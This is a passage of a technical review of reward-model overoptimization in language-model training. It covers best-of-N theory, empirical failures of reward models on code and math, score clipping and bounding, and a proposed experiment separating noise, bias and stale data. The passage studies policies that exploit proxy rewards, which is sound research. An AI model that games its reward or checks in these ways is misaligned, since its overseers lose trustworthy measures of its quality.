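Gui and colleagues also work out what one more draw is worth. A new draw matters only if it beats the best one so far. The chance that the first N draws all fall below quantile u and the new one lands above it is u^N · (1 − u), which gives

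V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall of Q at u. The factor in front of dQ(u) is never negative, so if Q never falls, extra draws never reduce the true reward. Best-of-N can therefore decline only if Q turns down somewhere. (The reverse does not hold, since a small dip in Q followed by a larger rise may leave no trace in the curve.)

The factor is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so whether a tenth draw helps depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 90th percentile, and whether a hundredth does, on the slope around the 99th. If Q has a single peak, so does V(N), and experimenters can stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps.

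With K stored responses per prompt, the estimate for any N up to K is

V(N) ≈ Σ v_j · C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), summed over j from N to K,

where v_j is the average true reward at rank j, counted from the lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *V-STaR* (2024) used the same formula to replace the earlier practice of repeatedly drawing small samples from the pool, which was slower and noisier.

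### Defects too rare to notice

The earlier limit on the effect of rare heavy-tailed errors has a counterpart for rare defects of any kind. If two reward models produce the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N

times the range of the true reward. For a defect in the top 0.1%, the limit is 1% of the range at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The defect stays nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ.

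For example, suppose Q(u) = u, except that the top 0.1% of responses are worthless. Then V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.999^(N+1). The true reward rises from 0.50 with one draw to 0.94 with 31, then falls to 0.89 at N = 100 and 0.37 at N = 1,000. The peak comes long before N = 1,000 because, after about 31 draws, another draw improves the expected reward so little that even a small added risk of selecting a worthless response outweighs the gain. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem, since only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a worthless response.

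*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, results at small budgets generally cannot predict results at large ones. In rejection sampling, which draws responses until one clears a score threshold, any accuracy observed up to a given budget is compatible with some scorers that later approach 100% accuracy and others that approach zero. In one experiment with a grade-school math question, scorers that performed alike at small budgets diverged at larger ones. Results from a pool of 256 responses therefore cannot rule out a decline at N = 10,000.

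### The same math answers, scored four ways

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems. Four open reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. This gave 16 combinations of task, reward model and input. The policy and its answers stayed fixed, so any difference between inputs had to come from the scoring.

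With the question included, no reward model showed a decline by N = 256 under the criterion used in their simulations. When the question was left out, only Tulu-3 8B did, and only on MATH-500. To find out why, they tried two more inputs for this model. One replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Correctness in the top 1%, relative to average | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 (95% interval) |
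|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| Question masked | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Questions shuffled | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

The answer-only drop is at least four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be a chance result from testing 20 conditions. When the results are computed at every N instead of a few selected values, the peak is at three draws, so Q starts to fall near the 75th percentile. This reward model was therefore going wrong well below the extreme top of its ranking.

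In the controls, the decline disappeared when the question was masked, so the missing question alone does not explain the failure. The answer-only input had also changed the chat format, presenting the answer as a user message instead of an assistant reply. That change may have caused the failure, alone or in combination with the missing question. The experiment did not test the question and answer together in one user message, which would separate these possibilities. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model also received the answers in the changed format, and its selections kept improving up to N = 256, so the format does not affect every reward model in this way.

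A preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure either, because Tulu's top 1% of responses in the failing condition were slightly shorter than the rest. They were also 2.6 points less likely to contain a boxed final answer, which the grading program looked for to check correctness. Since the shortfall in correctness was only 3.1 points, much of the failure may come from answers that didn't state a result in the required form, rather than from worse mathematics.

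### Most failures occur in code

The same team then used PPE, a public benchmark for reward models with 32 responses per prompt from four base policies. Its five tasks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 combinations. For each combination, they took the average correctness of the four highest-scored responses to a prompt and subtracted the average for all responses to that prompt. They call this difference the tail excess.

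It was negative in six combinations, all of them in Python programming.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Drop from the best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
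| Starling 7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Four of the six models ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, and selecting with them did harm from the second draw onward, so most of these cases are not overoptimization in the usual sense. Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise and fall, the pattern that the three explanations are meant to account for. That pattern therefore appeared clearly in only one of 65 combinations, at least up to 32 draws. As a check on the method, the team tested a scorer that simply rewards verbosity. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the test can detect a crude length bias.

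The failures depended on which base policy wrote the code. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on responses by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on responses by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between base policies. A reward model that passes this test with one policy may therefore fail it with another.

To test whether the tail excess predicts harm, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best limit on N there and measured the gain over N = 32 in the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and in nine of them a limit chosen this way clearly helped. Eight of the nine were in programming. They then compared three warning signs by how often each gave a harmful case a higher risk than a harmless one:

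- tail excess: 98.3% of the time (95% interval 95.4% to 99.8%)
- share of pairs ranked correctly: 97.2% (92.7% to 99.5%)
- spread of the top scores, which failed to predict harm, as mentioned earlier: 35.5%.

The tail excess almost measures the harm directly, so its success mainly shows that the result carries over to new prompts. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, which is more surprising. The worthless-top example shows that a reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still fail, but the models that failed here were poor rankers in general. Nine harmful cases are too few to show which of the two measures is better.

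### Errors confined to the best responses

Fixed-pool tests concern best-of-N, but the same reasoning extends to training with a KL penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assume that the base policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward rearranges these values without changing their distribution. The KL divergence then depends only on the penalty weight λ, and the optimal policy has an average true reward of

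∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/λ) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du.

This is the best-of-N formula with e^(u/λ) in place of N·u^(N−1). At λ = 0.01, the top 1% of responses get 63% of the weight, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 3.6 nats. Both values are nearly the same as in best-of-100.

They used the formula to compare proxies that reverse the order of the best responses with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. The table shows how often the optimized policy's response would beat a random response from the base policy.

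| KL divergence | Correct order | Best 10% reversed | Other 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 nats | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 2.5 nats | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| 3.6 nats | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| 5.9 nats | 99.9% | 90% | 99.9% |

Errors among the best responses barely matter at first but cause true reward to decline later, while errors among the rest do harm early and then stop mattering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. The formula supports this for strong optimization, though reversing the order of the best 10% lowers true reward relatively little, because the policy still ends up choosing from that 10%. True reward can fall below its starting level only if the proxy gives its highest scores to responses that are worse than average. The proxy in this model never exceeds 1, so the decline doesn't require a heavy tail.

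In their training experiments, they tried to improve the reward among the highest-scored responses, where it should matter most. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of weighted criteria for each prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a response met. GPT-4.1 then compared two strong responses to the prompt and revised the checklist to tell them apart. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on these rewards. These are the results for medical questions. The win rate is against a stronger model of the same size, and HealthBench is a separate benchmark with criteria written by experts.

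| Responses used to revise the checklist | Agreement with the judge on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
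| Four pairs from 16 leading models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

(Ties counted as errors, so figures below 50% do not mean that the checklists did worse than chance.)

In longer training runs, policies trained on the original checklists, or on checklists revised with a single pair, peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Policies trained on checklists revised with four varied pairs declined much later. This pattern appeared on both medical and financial questions, in the separate benchmarks as well as the win rates.

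The comparison between the two single pairs is the most informative because both involved the same amount of revision. The better model's pair improved agreement on strong responses and slightly reduced it on weak ones, and the policy improved. The four-pair checklists went through more revision and were also more accurate on weak responses, so the policy's later decline with them cannot be attributed to accuracy in the high-reward region alone. The HealthBench scores are more trustworthy than the win rates because GPT-4.1 both revised the checklists and judged the win rates.

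Conventional reward models did not benefit from strong responses in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the policy won 22.4% of comparisons, compared with 26.8% when the base policy wrote the pairs. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at 0.30. The base policy rarely produces excellent responses, and another model's excellent responses differ from its own in many ways besides quality. Reward models may therefore score the top responses poorly because of a form of distribution shift.

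### Several causes can produce the same downturn

When every answer is either right or wrong, the odds that a response with score s is right are the base policy's odds multiplied by

p₁(s)/p₀(s),

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the scores of right and wrong answers. Q turns down wherever this ratio falls. Heavy-tailed independent noise brings the ratio back toward 1 at high scores. A larger variance among wrong answers brings it toward zero. A bias can lower it at any score, by raising the scores of wrong answers that share some feature.

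Independent noise cannot push the top of the ranking below average in Q, so a below-average Q there rules it out as the cause. In Tulu's answer-only condition, the interval for the top 1% lay entirely below the average. Selecting with Starling, InternLM2 7B or Nemotron produced clearly worse programs than random selection would have. Something other than independent noise must therefore have caused these four failures. Eurus's overall deficit is too small to support the same conclusion.

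Unequal variance seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem, across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that wrote the responses. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the larger variance. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-N accuracy would rise and then fall in all of these cases as N grows. But the scores often failed a test of normality, so 71% is not an estimate of how often accuracy actually falls.

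They also show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls. With one Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at N = 32 to 37% at N = 8,192, but on the problems where they found overoptimization, it fell from 16% to 4%. This drop is less striking than it looks, because with 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the outcome for each problem depends on a handful of top-scored responses. Even a good reward model will sometimes give a wrong answer the highest score, and accuracy on that problem will then fall.

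Holding the policy fixed rules out drift during training as the cause of a downturn. Distribution shift is still possible, because the reward model may be unfamiliar with the responses in the pool from the start. That could explain Eurus's opposite results on code by Llama and by Claude, but so could a bias toward some feature that is common in only one policy's code.

### Matching wrong answers with right ones

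Gui and colleagues looked for such habits in the Python programs. The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had explanatory text outside the code, but less often included examples or tests. These differences suggest that the reward models gave polished programs higher scores. However, high-scoring correct programs may share these features, which would then not explain why wrong programs get top scores.

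Matching could settle this for features that experimenters can measure:

1. For each prompt, pair every wrong response with a right response from the same base policy that has a similar length, amount of explanation and number of examples. Ignore the scores while pairing.
2. Discard the responses that have no partner, rank the rest again and recompute Q.
3. As a control, repeat the procedure with the same number of right and wrong responses, paired at random.

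The experimenter should pair wrong responses from the whole pool. If they chose only wrong responses with high scores, most would outscore their partners because of that selection, and the downturn would seem to remain after any matching. The features used for matching also should not determine correctness. A program that fails to parse is always wrong, so it has no possible partner.

In the matched pool, the listed features are equally common among right and wrong responses. A bonus for length still affects the ranking, but it acts like independent noise and no longer favors wrong responses. If the listed features caused the failure, correctness among the top-ranked responses should return to at least the pool's average, although a smaller dip could remain. If correctness stays below average in both the matched pool and the control, the cause must be an unmeasured feature or noise that is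 larger for wrong responses. Comparing the spread of scores among right and wrong responses would help distinguish these two causes, since matching has already removed any difference in spread that comes from the listed features.

The public programming data should be large enough to detect the largest deficits, such as those of Starling and InternLM2 7B. With all 507 prompts, the interval for Starling's loss at N = 32 extended about 4 points either way. If half the prompts had enough matched pairs, it would widen to about 5 points, which is still narrow enough for those two models but too wide for Eurus, the one model whose curve clearly rose before it fell. Testing that case usefully would need new responses, preferably several hundred per prompt and all from Claude 3 Haiku, where the decline was steepest.

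## Changing the optimizer or the score scale

Unlike best-of-N, training with a KL penalty depends on the distances between the proxy scores as well as their order. Experimenters can therefore keep the reward model and its data fixed, pass each finished score through a strictly increasing function g, and train a new policy on g(U). Best-of-N still returns the same responses, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty now gives each response a probability proportional to

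π₀(y|x) · e^(g(U)/λ).

The natural choice is a g with an upper limit. If the decline disappears with this g, the size of the extreme scores mattered. If it persists, the reward model ranks poor responses too high. But limiting the score also weakens the optimization, which can remove a decline whatever its cause, so the comparison is valid only at equal KL divergence.

### Extreme scores and wrong order

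Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the proxy U matches it perfectly, except that one response in a billion is an exploit of average quality with a score of 100. As developers lower the penalty weight λ, the exploit starts to make up most of the outputs at about λ = 4.8. At that point, the average true reward of the ordinary responses has risen by only 0.2 standard deviations. If developers use σ(U) instead, which lies between 0 and 1, the exploit still has the highest score, but it leads a response that originally scored 3 by only 0.05. It then starts to make up most of the outputs at about λ = 0.0009, after the average true reward has risen by more than 5 standard deviations.

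Bounding the scores has no comparable effect in the earlier three-response example, where the proxy rewards were 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 and the last response was the worst. With these scores, the worst response becomes as common as the best at a penalty weight of λ = 0.006. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks (0.5, 0 and 1) moves this point to λ = 0.16. In both cases, the KL divergence at this point is about 1.5 nats, and the true reward has fallen from 0.74 to 0.65. The new scale changes the penalty weight at which the failure appears, but hardly changes the divergence.

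The top-ranked response is poor in both examples. Lowering λ can reduce the ideal policy's true reward only if the score ranks some response above a better one. For a given prompt, lowering λ raises the average true reward whenever V and g(U) are positively correlated under the current policy, and the correlation cannot be negative if V never falls as the rank rises. Bounding the score helps when the misranked responses are so rare that only an enormous score would justify the divergence needed to favor them.

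Best-of-N fits the same framework. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is the optimal policy for the score log u, where u is a response's quantile, with a penalty weight of 1/(N−1). Switching from best-of-N to ideal reinforcement learning therefore only changes the score scale. PPO is not ideal, so comparing it with best-of-N also includes the effects of any training problems.

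One of their results seems to conflict with this. They trained reward models on data in which the preferred response always began with a stock phrase, then tested them on pairs in which the rejected response had the phrase. Quantile scores ranked more of these pairs correctly than raw scores did. But the paper also proves that exact quantiles never reverse the order of two responses to a prompt. Ties may explain the difference, because two different scores can get the same quantile when quantiles are estimated from a limited sample.

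### Hard clipping erases the order

Clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap, so those responses tie and best-of-N chooses among them at random. With a cap at the 99th percentile, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a random response from the top 1%, and its KL divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reward model's worst mistakes are in the top 0.1%, only about a tenth of the selected responses now come from that group. A decline that disappears after clipping may therefore have occurred because the reward model ranked the top responses in the wrong order, since clipping removes that ranking.

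A smooth function such as the sigmoid avoids this in principle, and experimenters can confirm it by checking that best-of-N still selects the same responses. In practice, rounding also creates ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, σ(z) rounds to 1 once z exceeds about 6.2, or about 17 with 32-bit numbers.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but only if the bound applies to each response. If developers instead maximize a bounded function of the average score, such as σ(E[U]), further increases in the average soon barely raise the objective. The policy then does best by keeping its divergence from the reference policy small, which again leads to catastrophic Goodhart.

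They also warn that bounding can make a reward worse when the true reward has extreme values, as in stock trading. Suppose a trade gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise. It loses about 9 units on average, but with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 it appears to gain 0.98. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping would have prevented the collapse in their PPO run with the word "the", but they report no run with clipping.

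### A bounded score acts like a stronger penalty

Transforming the score by g multiplies small differences near a score U by g′(U), so the effective penalty weight is λ/g′(U). For a sigmoid centered on a reference response, this weight is 4λ at the reference, 22λ at 3 points above it and 150λ at 5 points above it. A policy trained on the bounded score may simply stop earlier. In an extreme case, *SHIFT* (2026) found that a sigmoid left so little difference between the rewards of good and bad samples that training a video generator practically stalled.

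Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, controlled for this. Their transformation was

g(U) = log σ(U − U_ref),

which is nearly linear for scores well below the reference U_ref and levels off above it. For helpfulness, they set U_ref at the estimated 85th percentile of the base policy's scores for each prompt. They trained policies by PPO with many penalty weights, using smaller weights for the transformed reward so that the divergences matched. At every divergence, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model. It also reduced two habits that the raw reward encouraged, which were writing lists and telling users to consult a professional.

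This is good evidence that the scale matters, but it doesn't show that extreme scores caused the damage, because two policies with the same average divergence can distribute it very differently across prompts. If scores are normal with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's divergence on a prompt is s²/(2λ²) nats, so a prompt with twice the spread has four times the divergence. Compressing high scores moves some of that divergence to prompts with poor answers, where there is more to gain. Using quantiles as scores would control for this, since Balashankar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then has the same divergence on every prompt.

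### Training on reshaped rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward transformations in PPO training of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy, with a penalty weight of 0.005. After one pass through the data, a language model judged the trained policies against the base policy on AlpacaEval 2, and the win rates were adjusted for length.

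| Reward given to PPO | Form of the transformation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Flat beyond a moving limit | 0.0% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | Linear | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | Linear, between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | Bounded above only | 47.6% |
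| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | Bounded on both sides | 70.8% |

The failure of clipping is weak evidence about whether fixed limits work, because the clipping cap rises with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. The decline shrank when Fu and colleagues imposed a fixed ceiling instead. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

Min-max scaling achieved nearly the same win rate as the sigmoid, even though at any given moment it leaves extreme scores as extreme as before relative to the others. Dividing all scores by their range R has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying λ by R, so much of the improvement probably came from weaker optimization. Standardizing is also linear, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range, and this may be why it didn't help. During a second pass through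 the data, however, the sigmoid's win rate held up while the min-max win rate fell.

The sigmoid also limits how far a policy can move from the base policy before the penalty outweighs any possible gain in reward. The base policy's average reward is exactly 0.5, because its response and the reference response come from the same distribution. No policy can average more than 1, so with λ = 0.005, any policy more than 100 nats away does worse on the training objective than the base policy. With raw scores, a gain of 5 points would offset the penalty for moving up to 1,000 nats.

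Some of the failures in these experiments were not overoptimization. When Fu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy on raw scores, the proxy reward first rose without a matching improvement, then collapsed along with the win rate. A policy that exploits its reward model should keep a high proxy reward. Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to PPO's value network, which has trouble predicting large and variable rewards, and credit much of the sigmoid's benefit to making that network more stable.

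GRPO has no value network. Constant changes of scale don't affect its standardized rewards, which cannot exceed 2 with five responses per group. Even so, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy reward kept rising. With the sigmoid, the win rate still fell, but ended near 62%. We would expect this pattern if the reward model ranked some fairly common responses wrongly. Each figure comes from one run and 256 test prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points.

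The sigmoid of the centered score is the reward model's estimate of how often a response beats the reference. This estimate matched the judge's win rate reasonably well up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, so here too the scores stopped tracking quality long before they became extreme.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal divergence

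*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier findings that best-of-N often achieves a higher win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same divergence. Such comparisons can mislead because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can increase its divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward.

The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy reward instead. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later peaked at a higher gold score. The similarity suggests that much of the decline comes from the reward model and not from the search method. But the plot cuts off the PPO curves at a proxy reward of 1.6, so it doesn't cover the strongest optimization.

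*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy without training. It is best-of-N sampling where N is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. With quantiles as scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. An experimenter can therefore see what a KL penalty would do to a fixed pool of responses without training failures affecting the result.

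Soft best-of-N draws one of N responses with probability proportional to e^(U/λ), where U is the response's score. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, it depends on the score scale. One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and planted an error in their ranking, so that the true reward fell as the proxy rose among the highest-scored responses. Under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell. When the error affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from N = 50 onward.

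In a second experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's labels and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, soft selection with the best λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was to ignore the proxy. Softer selection limits the damage when a proxy ranks responses in the wrong order, but it does not correct the ranking. Choosing λ also requires some true rewards for calibration.

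Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases, but this isn't true of every bounded reward. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its score is between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, the average true reward rises from 0.60 at N = 1 to 0.72 at N = 2, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The theorem does hold if the average true reward turns at most once as the score quantile rises, a result Gui and colleagues proved for best-of-N. This condition matters in practice because the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues looks for a single peak.

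### The range that best-of-N cannot reach

Best-of-65,536 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, while the PPO runs of Wolf and colleagues passed 200. Best-of-N would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to reach 200 nats. If all of a policy's divergence came from shifting the average of one normally distributed feature, 10 nats would move that average by 4.5 standard deviations and 200 nats by 20. Much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, a reward model that ranks responses well at 10 nats may, at 200 nats, be scoring text that the base policy would almost never write. Agreement between the two methods at low divergence is therefore weak evidence about the range where reinforcement learning fails.

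Best-of-N can still be useful in that range if it starts from a trained policy instead of the base policy. No one appears to have run the following test:

1. Train policies by PPO on four versions of the same score: unchanged, smoothly bounded, clipped at a similar level, and stretched so that high scores lie further apart. Adjust λ so that the runs cover the same range of divergence.
2. Save each policy at 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 nats, and measure its true reward.
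3. At each checkpoint, draw 64 responses per prompt and compare the true reward of the highest-scored one with the average of all 64.

For the smooth bound, the experimenter could use

g(U) = −η · log(1 + e^((T − U)/η)),

which has a slope near 1 below a target T and levels off above it over a width set by η. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) uses a reward with these properties for image models and calibrates both constants on real examples, with η equal to half the interquartile range of their scores.

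The third step adds only 3.2 nats and gives the same result at any score scale. If the highest-scored responses are worse than average just as the true reward begins to fall, the scores rank responses wrongly at that point, and rescaling cannot correct the ranking. If they are better than average but further PPO training still lowers the true reward, the cause is either the sizes of the scores or the training algorithm. Comparing the four versions at equal divergence helps to separate these two causes. A decline that comes earlier with stretched scores and later with bounded ones suggests that the sizes of the scores are the cause, while a decline that is the same in all four suggests the algorithm.

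## A combined experiment that varies all three causes

An experiment that combines heavy-tailed noise, bias and stale training data in every possible way would show how much each contributes to the loss of true reward when all three are present, and whether two of them do more damage together than separately. Changing one cause at a time can show only whether that cause is enough to lower true reward. No one appears to have run the combined experiment, although several published experiments come close.

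### What researchers have already combined

The broadest study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), trained simulated robots to reach for a target, feed a patient and scratch an itch. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons and ranked 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly. Policies trained on these learned rewards succeeded in 10% of reaching trials, 60% of feeding trials and 1% of itch-scratching trials, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. The team then varied irrelevant input features, noise in the preferences and missing information, mostly one at a time. They measured distribution shift as an outcome rather than setting it themselves.

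One cause can produce another. Tien and colleagues found that noisy preferences led to policies that moved further from the reward model's training data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports the same for language models. With noisy labels, the policy's KL divergence grew larger and its gold score fell late in training. Experimenters should therefore define each cause by what they change rather than by what they measure afterward.

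Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, varied three properties of the reward while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic. Starting from correct rewards of 0 or 1, they flipped some at random, shifted the balance between rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones, and tied the reward to the policy's own most common answer. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Tying the reward to the most common answer helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. These rewards cannot exceed 1, so they have no heavy tail, and there was no learned reward model that could become outdated.

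Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest design in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They biased a reward model for or against four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They tested eight combinations of these biases and an unbiased control on six starting policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 54 runs. They committed to their forecasts and analysis before the first run.

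Two of their results are useful for a larger experiment. First, the effects of even closely related biases were not additive. Deleting headers and bold text from a response lowered its score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all of them lowered it by 0.49. Second, the results of short runs did not hold in longer ones. The team ranked six of the combinations by how much they changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. A forecast made before training matched the ranking over steps 20 to 30 almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the ranking had reversed and the correlation was −0.77. However, this experiment varied only bias, with no heavy-tailed noise and no comparison of old and new training data.

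Outside reward modeling, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes a framework for classifiers that combines label noise with either a spurious correlation or missing data, each at a chosen strength. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) gives a theoretical reason not to assume that such effects are additive. A harder shift causes more error than an easier one when there is little label noise, but less error when there is enough noise.

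### The eight cells

The proposed experiment would have two levels of each cause: light-tailed or heavy-tailed noise, no harmful bias or a planted one, and on-policy or stale data for the reward model. This gives eight cells.

To generate the noise, the experimenter would run each response through a frozen language model and project its internal activations onto a random direction, which gives a number z that is roughly standard normal under the base policy. The error added to the score is s · z in the light-tailed cells and s · T(z) in the heavy-tailed cells, where T is the earlier transformation to a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. Similar responses receive similar errors, so the policy can gradually learn to produce responses with larger errors, which it could not do if the noise came from a hash. Each seed uses a new direction so that the noise does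 not favor the same feature in every run. The experimenter should also check that z is unrelated to length and to the gold score under the base policy.

Whether an error acts as noise or bias depends partly on what the policy can learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the policy cannot exploit them. The planted errors must also persist when a prompt is repeated. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared four patterns of flipped test results in training on code, but it redrew the flips each time a prompt came up again.

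To create the bias, the experimenter would choose the winner of each comparison by gold score plus a bonus for length. In the cells without a harmful bias, the bonus would instead go to a harmless feature, such as one of two equally good opening phrases. The experimenter would set the size of this bonus so that both kinds of proxy start out equally accurate.

Every cell would start with 10,000 comparisons of base-policy responses. After every further 10 nats, the experimenter would add 1,000 new comparisons and retrain the proxy from the same checkpoint on all comparisons collected so far. In the stale cells, both responses in each new pair would come from the base policy. In the on-policy cells, half the new pairs would contain two responses from the current policy, and the other half would pair a response from the current policy with one from the base policy. All cells would therefore have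 the same number of labels and the same retraining schedule.

Bias and stale data are likely to reinforce each other. In the earlier example, quality is V = q − 0.1 l², where l is length. Suppose the preference for length comes from labelers who add a bonus of l. A linear reward model fitted only to base-policy responses keeps giving length a weight of 1. By a = 15, where a is one over the penalty weight, true reward is 10 points below its peak.

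If the experimenter instead refits the model continuously on current responses with the same biased labels, the weight falls to 1 − 0.2m at an average length of m, as in the earlier distribution-shift example. Length then settles at

m = a/(1 + 0.2a),

or 3.75 when a = 15, and true reward never declines. With unbiased labels, a stale model gives length no weight, so true reward doesn't decline in that case either. In this example, the whole loss comes from the combination.

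| Part of the experiment | Proposed setting |
|---|---|
| Policy | 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers |
| Proxy reward model | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Gold model that labels | Open reward model with 8 billion parameters |
| Gold model that evaluates | Reward model of similar size from another developer |
| Optimizer | RLOO with unstandardized rewards and λ = 0.0001 |
| Range | 0 to 250 nats, with a checkpoint every 10 nats |
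| Evaluation | 1,000 held-out prompts |
| Seeds | Ten per cell, 80 runs in total |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It has no value network that could fail, and extreme rewards reach the policy unless the experimenter standardizes them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) shows how large these extremes can be. When audits heavily fined a random 2% of responses, the worst response in training scored 28.7 points below the average it was compared with. The largest shortfall was 7.5 points with smaller fines on 20% of responses, and 1.3 points without audits.

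The range has to extend past the point where true reward is likely to collapse. Coste and colleagues usually ended their curves at 150 nats, where the decline was already visible, but in Wolf and colleagues' first round, true reward collapsed only after about 200 nats.

The outcome is how far true reward falls from its peak to the last checkpoint, in standard deviations of the evaluating gold model's score under the base policy. This measure is biased upward, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If 25 checkpoints have independent errors of 0.03, a flat curve will appear to fall by about 0.06. The experimenter should therefore locate the peak on half of the prompts and measure the fall on the other half.

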